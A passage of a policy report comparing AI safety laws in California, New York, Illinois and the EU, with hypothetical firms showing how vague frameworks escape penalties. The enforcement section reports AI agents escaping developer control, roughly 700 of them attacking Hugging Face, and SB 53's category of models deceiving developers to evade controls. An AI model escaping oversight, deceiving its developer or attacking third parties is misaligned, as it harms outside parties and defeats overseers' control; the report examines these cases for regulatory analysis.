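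Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting risk management to demonstrating that it works as intended. That is true for a company like Harrow, but a compliance audit wouldn't catch a useless test like Quill's. The law's independence requirement is also weaker than the system that reduced false reports in Gujarat, because each developer still chooses and pays its auditor.

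The Illinois and New York laws set the same maximum penalties and the same 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Both bar private lawsuits over violations, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's SB 53 doesn't explicitly bar them, though it lets only the attorney general seek civil penalties and allows employees to sue over retaliation.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a standard directly, so developers can break the law even if they keep all their own commitments. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the law presumes to include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

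The words "adequate" and "mitigate" leave a lot to interpretation. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories write a safety and security framework, divide each systemic risk into measurable tiers, and justify where they draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk. They can go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model and normally have to bring in independent evaluators.

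A company can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but refusing to sign doesn't exempt it from the law. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has to find another way to show the Commission that it complies. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The Commission can demand documents and information, and if these aren't enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can ask for access to the source code, and it can order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw a model. It judges breaches itself, subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers to a request for information.

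| Law | Must the developer publish a framework? | Must it follow its framework? | Must it meet an outside safety standard? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Yes | Yes | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois' SB 315, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Yes | Yes, with a yearly audit | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
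| EU AI Act | No, though signatories to the Code give one to the AI Office | Only as a way of meeting the standard | Yes | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The size of the penalty matters when following a rule would delay a launch. Suppose Harrow has $2 billion in annual revenue and would lose $20 million by holding a model back for four weeks to complete a required test. The largest Californian penalty for one violation is $1 million, so Harrow would save money by skipping the test even if it were certain to get caught. The largest European fine would be $60 million, so Harrow would expect to lose money by skipping the test if it thought the chance of paying that fine was more than one in three. In California, the risk of a bad reputation or a court order might still deter Harrow.

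### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". According to Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no authority can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

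A voluntary promise can still have legal consequences, because American consumer law generally prohibits companies from deceiving the public. If a company advertised that an external auditor had checked its controls when none had, a regulator could treat the advertisement as deceptive without enforcing the promise itself. The same reasoning applies to a safety framework that no statute requires.

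### The strict company and the vague one

The duty to follow one's own framework can punish the more careful of two companies. Suppose Harrow and Pell now both come under SB 53. Pell's single sentence wouldn't cover the ten subjects, so its lawyers write a longer framework. The passage on testing reads:

> Our experts assess each model using methods suited to its capabilities. Leadership reviews the findings and applies proportionate safeguards.

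Harrow's equivalent reads:

> Before release, outside testers spend four weeks trying to obtain help with a biological weapon. We do not release the model if they succeed.

Harrow tests nine models for four weeks each but the tenth for only three, so it has broken its framework once and could owe up to $1 million. Pell tests each of its ten models for an afternoon. It would still have complied with its framework if its experts thought an afternoon was suitable, and a prosecutor would have trouble showing that they didn't.

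SB 53 makes an exception for mistakes, but it doesn't help Harrow. A company isn't liable for a false statement that it made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. The exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly but wrongly claimed to have run a test could avoid liability for the claim and still be liable for not running the test. The only relief for a minor lapse is that the penalty depends on severity and the attorney general can choose not to sue. Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 would presumably have been a minor lapse if this law had applied to it.

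Harrow could also change its framework. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it. The law is unclear about whether the old version still binds the company during those days. If the old version doesn't, Harrow could shorten its test, release the model the next day and publish its justification a month later. A court might well object, since the law requires a company to publish the framework that it follows. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by making changes that loosen a framework take effect only after publication.

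The ten subjects do set a minimum. They rule out a one-line policy, and a company must describe how it handles internal use. But a company can cover a subject without committing itself to anything, as Pell's new framework does.

A better reply is that companies with vague commitments still have to make statements about what they did. With each release, Pell has to summarise its risk assessments and their results. It can't truthfully describe an afternoon's work as extensive testing, and SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If the report says the testing took one afternoon, readers can judge whether that was enough. But this works only if the report has to include that kind of detail, and the law requires only summaries.

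The AI Act avoids much of the problem because a company with a vague framework still has to meet the same standard. The Commission could ask Pell why an afternoon was enough to assess the risk, but it would have to defend its own view of what was enough, and there is little settled science to support any such view.

### Whether legal force has made frameworks vaguer

A company that expects penalties for broken promises has a reason to promise less. There is some evidence that companies think this way, but none of it isolates the effect of the law.

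Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and described it as its framework for complying with that law. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy that could differ from what regulators required. Two months later, Anthropic replaced its pause pledge, which was in the voluntary policy.

Having two documents is sensible because a company can try ambitious rules in the voluntary policy without risking a penalty whenever one proves impractical. The drawback is that the company can put the promises it is sure of keeping in the binding document and the difficult ones in the voluntary policy. Outsiders who rate the voluntary policy would then be scoring the text that matters less in court.

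The two documents may not be legally separate. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which also seems to describe the Responsible Scaling Policy. A prosecutor could argue that Anthropic has two frameworks and must follow both. The rule against misleading statements would also apply to the company's public statements about either one.

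A dispute over OpenAI shows how ambiguous wording can help a company. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having "High" cyber abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model, and that OpenAI had breached SB 53 by releasing it without them. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also work on their own for long periods.

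OpenAI's reading may be what its staff always intended. But a company that can explain its own ambiguous text after a release has an advantage over one with clear rules. The case shows why a lawyer might leave such a passage vague, though it doesn't show that liability made this one vague, because OpenAI probably wrote it before the law existed.

The timing of other changes doesn't help much either. xAI replaced firm commitments with "may" in August 2025, a month before California enacted SB 53. It could have been anticipating the law or have wanted more freedom anyway. The Future of Life Institute found that companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so the laws seem to have produced longer documents. Finding out whether those documents also promise less would require counting the firm commitments in each framework before and after the laws. With so few companies,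 even that might be inconclusive.

### What authorities have enforced

These laws, like developers' frameworks, can be strict on paper but have little effect if nobody enforces them. Most are too new for a fair test, since New York's hasn't taken effect and the framework duties in Illinois are more than a year away. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It will probably start any case by requesting information, and such a request doesn't establish that a company has broken the law.

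The main public cases and inquiries in the United States by December 2026 were these:

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The Midas Project accuses OpenAI of breaching SB 53 | Allegation, which OpenAI disputes |
| September 2026 | California's attorney general opens an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face and subpoenas OpenAI | Led to the lawsuit of 16 November |
| 30 September 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission official confirms an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies | Inquiry |
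| 12 November 2026 | Four groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Allegation |
| 16 November 2026 | California's attorney general sues OpenAI | Allegation, which OpenAI disputes |

The Federal Trade Commission enforces the national law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that an official had confirmed the inquiry. Axios reported that it had begun weeks earlier, before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have been the original reason for it.

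The attack fell outside California's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or injury, caused either by a model escaping control or by unauthorised access to its weights. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get round its controls, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. About 700 agents could therefore attack another company without creating a duty to report it under SB 53.

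Lawmakers had widened this gap during the bill's passage by limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. That spares companies from reporting trivial events, but it also excludes most of the near misses a regulator could learn from. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training and testing, and to cover conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. In an executive order of 18 September, Governor Newsom asked for expert advice by 16 November on adding loss-of-control events to the incidents companies must report.

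That same day, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. The complaint also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These claims have not yet been tested in court, as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes.

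The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, both older than SB 53, even though the charge of broken policies resembles a case under SB 53. One possible reason is that the older laws offer stronger remedies. SB 53 lets the attorney general recover a penalty from a company that ignores its framework, but in this suit Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The older laws also don't require him to prove that a particular sentence in a framework was precise enough to break.

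He is asking for a penalty of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. It would take 400 such violations to equal the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The total will depend on how the court counts violations. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents once, but it could owe far more if the court counted each misled customer.

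OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic, Google and Meta have disclosed incidents of their own, which gives his objection some support. But it does little to answer the claim that OpenAI misled people, which depends on what OpenAI promised and did. Pusateri also called the company's effort to understand and address its models' misbehaviour extensive and transparent, but the attorney general complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If he is right, even an official with legal powers has had trouble getting the records that a compliance case needs.

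The suit by four groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, also relies on the Unfair Competition Law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) goes beyond broken promises and alleges that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm from their technology. In effect, the groups are asking a judge to apply a safety standard that California's legislature chose not to write. The case could matter a great deal if it succeeds, but judges may be reluctant to apply such a standard.

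At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT, including dangerous medical advice and encouragement of suicide. Those cases also have little to do with safety frameworks.

It is hard to tell why there are no known penalties under SB 53. Companies may be complying, the attorney general may be missing violations, or he may be settling problems privately. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that in November 2025 he was still planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", so his office may have lacked the staff to find a skipped test. Incident reports and internal risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowers, but the figures will be anonymised and combined, so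 readers won't be able to tell which company had an incident.

### How prosecutors judge a compliance programme

The US Department of Justice has long distinguished working compliance programmes from what its manual calls a "paper program". When prosecutors investigate a company for a crime such as bribery, they examine the programme that should have prevented it. Their conclusions affect whether they charge the company, how large a fine they seek, and whether they require an outside monitor. The same method would suit assessments of AI developers, although the department's guidance isn't a safety standard for them.

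In *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), the US Justice Department's Criminal Division tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's compliance programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice. Prosecutors assess the programme both at the time of the offence and at the time of the charging decision, so a company gets credit for fixing it in between.

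Prosecutors judge design by whether the company has identified the risks of its particular business and adapted its rules to them. Quill would have trouble with this test, since its 100 blunt requests don't cover the risk from a patient user. Prosecutors judge authority by whether the compliance staff have enough seniority, money and access to data, and whether the company has ever stopped or changed a deal because of their concerns. The equivalent question for an AI developer is whether its safety team has ever held back a launch.

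To answer the third question, prosecutors look for evidence that the programme operated. They look at what the company's internal audits covered and found, how often it tested its controls, and what managers did about the results. They examine how the company investigated earlier complaints, including whether the investigators were independent and how far up the company they looked. They also ask whether the company identified the root cause of the misconduct, whether it had missed earlier warnings, and whether it disciplined those responsible, including managers who failed to supervise them.

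Harrow would do badly because its managers skipped four tests and faced no consequences. Prosecutors would count it in Harrow's favour if its own audit had found the first skipped test within a week and the company had cut the responsible manager's bonus and changed the release system. Under the guidance, prosecutors should not assume that a programme failed merely because somebody broke the rules, and should treat early detection as a strong sign that it worked. This is a better way to treat a company that reports its own lapses than deducting marks for each one.

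Prosecutors have two advantages over people who rate AI developers. They can compel a company to hand over records, and they usually start from a known offence, so they know where to look. A rater checking whether a developer's programme works in practice has to find the failures first.

The guidance also tells prosecutors not to use a rigid formula, and they don't score companies. None of the AI laws covered above uses letter grades or maturity levels either. California's courts set a penalty based on the violation's severity, and the Commission considers a violation's gravity and duration. The tiers in the EU's Code of Practice grade the risk from a model, not the quality of its developer's governance.

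American judges sentencing a company for a crime come closest to using a score. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a company starts with five culpability points, and an effective compliance programme takes off three. With no other adjustments, that lowers the recommended fine from 1 to 2 times a base amount to 0.4 to 0.8 times, so a company facing $10 million to $20 million would instead face $4 million to $8 million.

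But a judge finds the programme itself either effective or not, with no grades in between, and judges rarely find one effective. The United States Sentencing Commission (2022) reports in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* that 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced since 1992 received the reduction. Companies with good programmes may seldom reach sentencing, so the figure doesn't show that such programmes are rare. Almost 90% of the organisations sentenced had no compliance programme at all.
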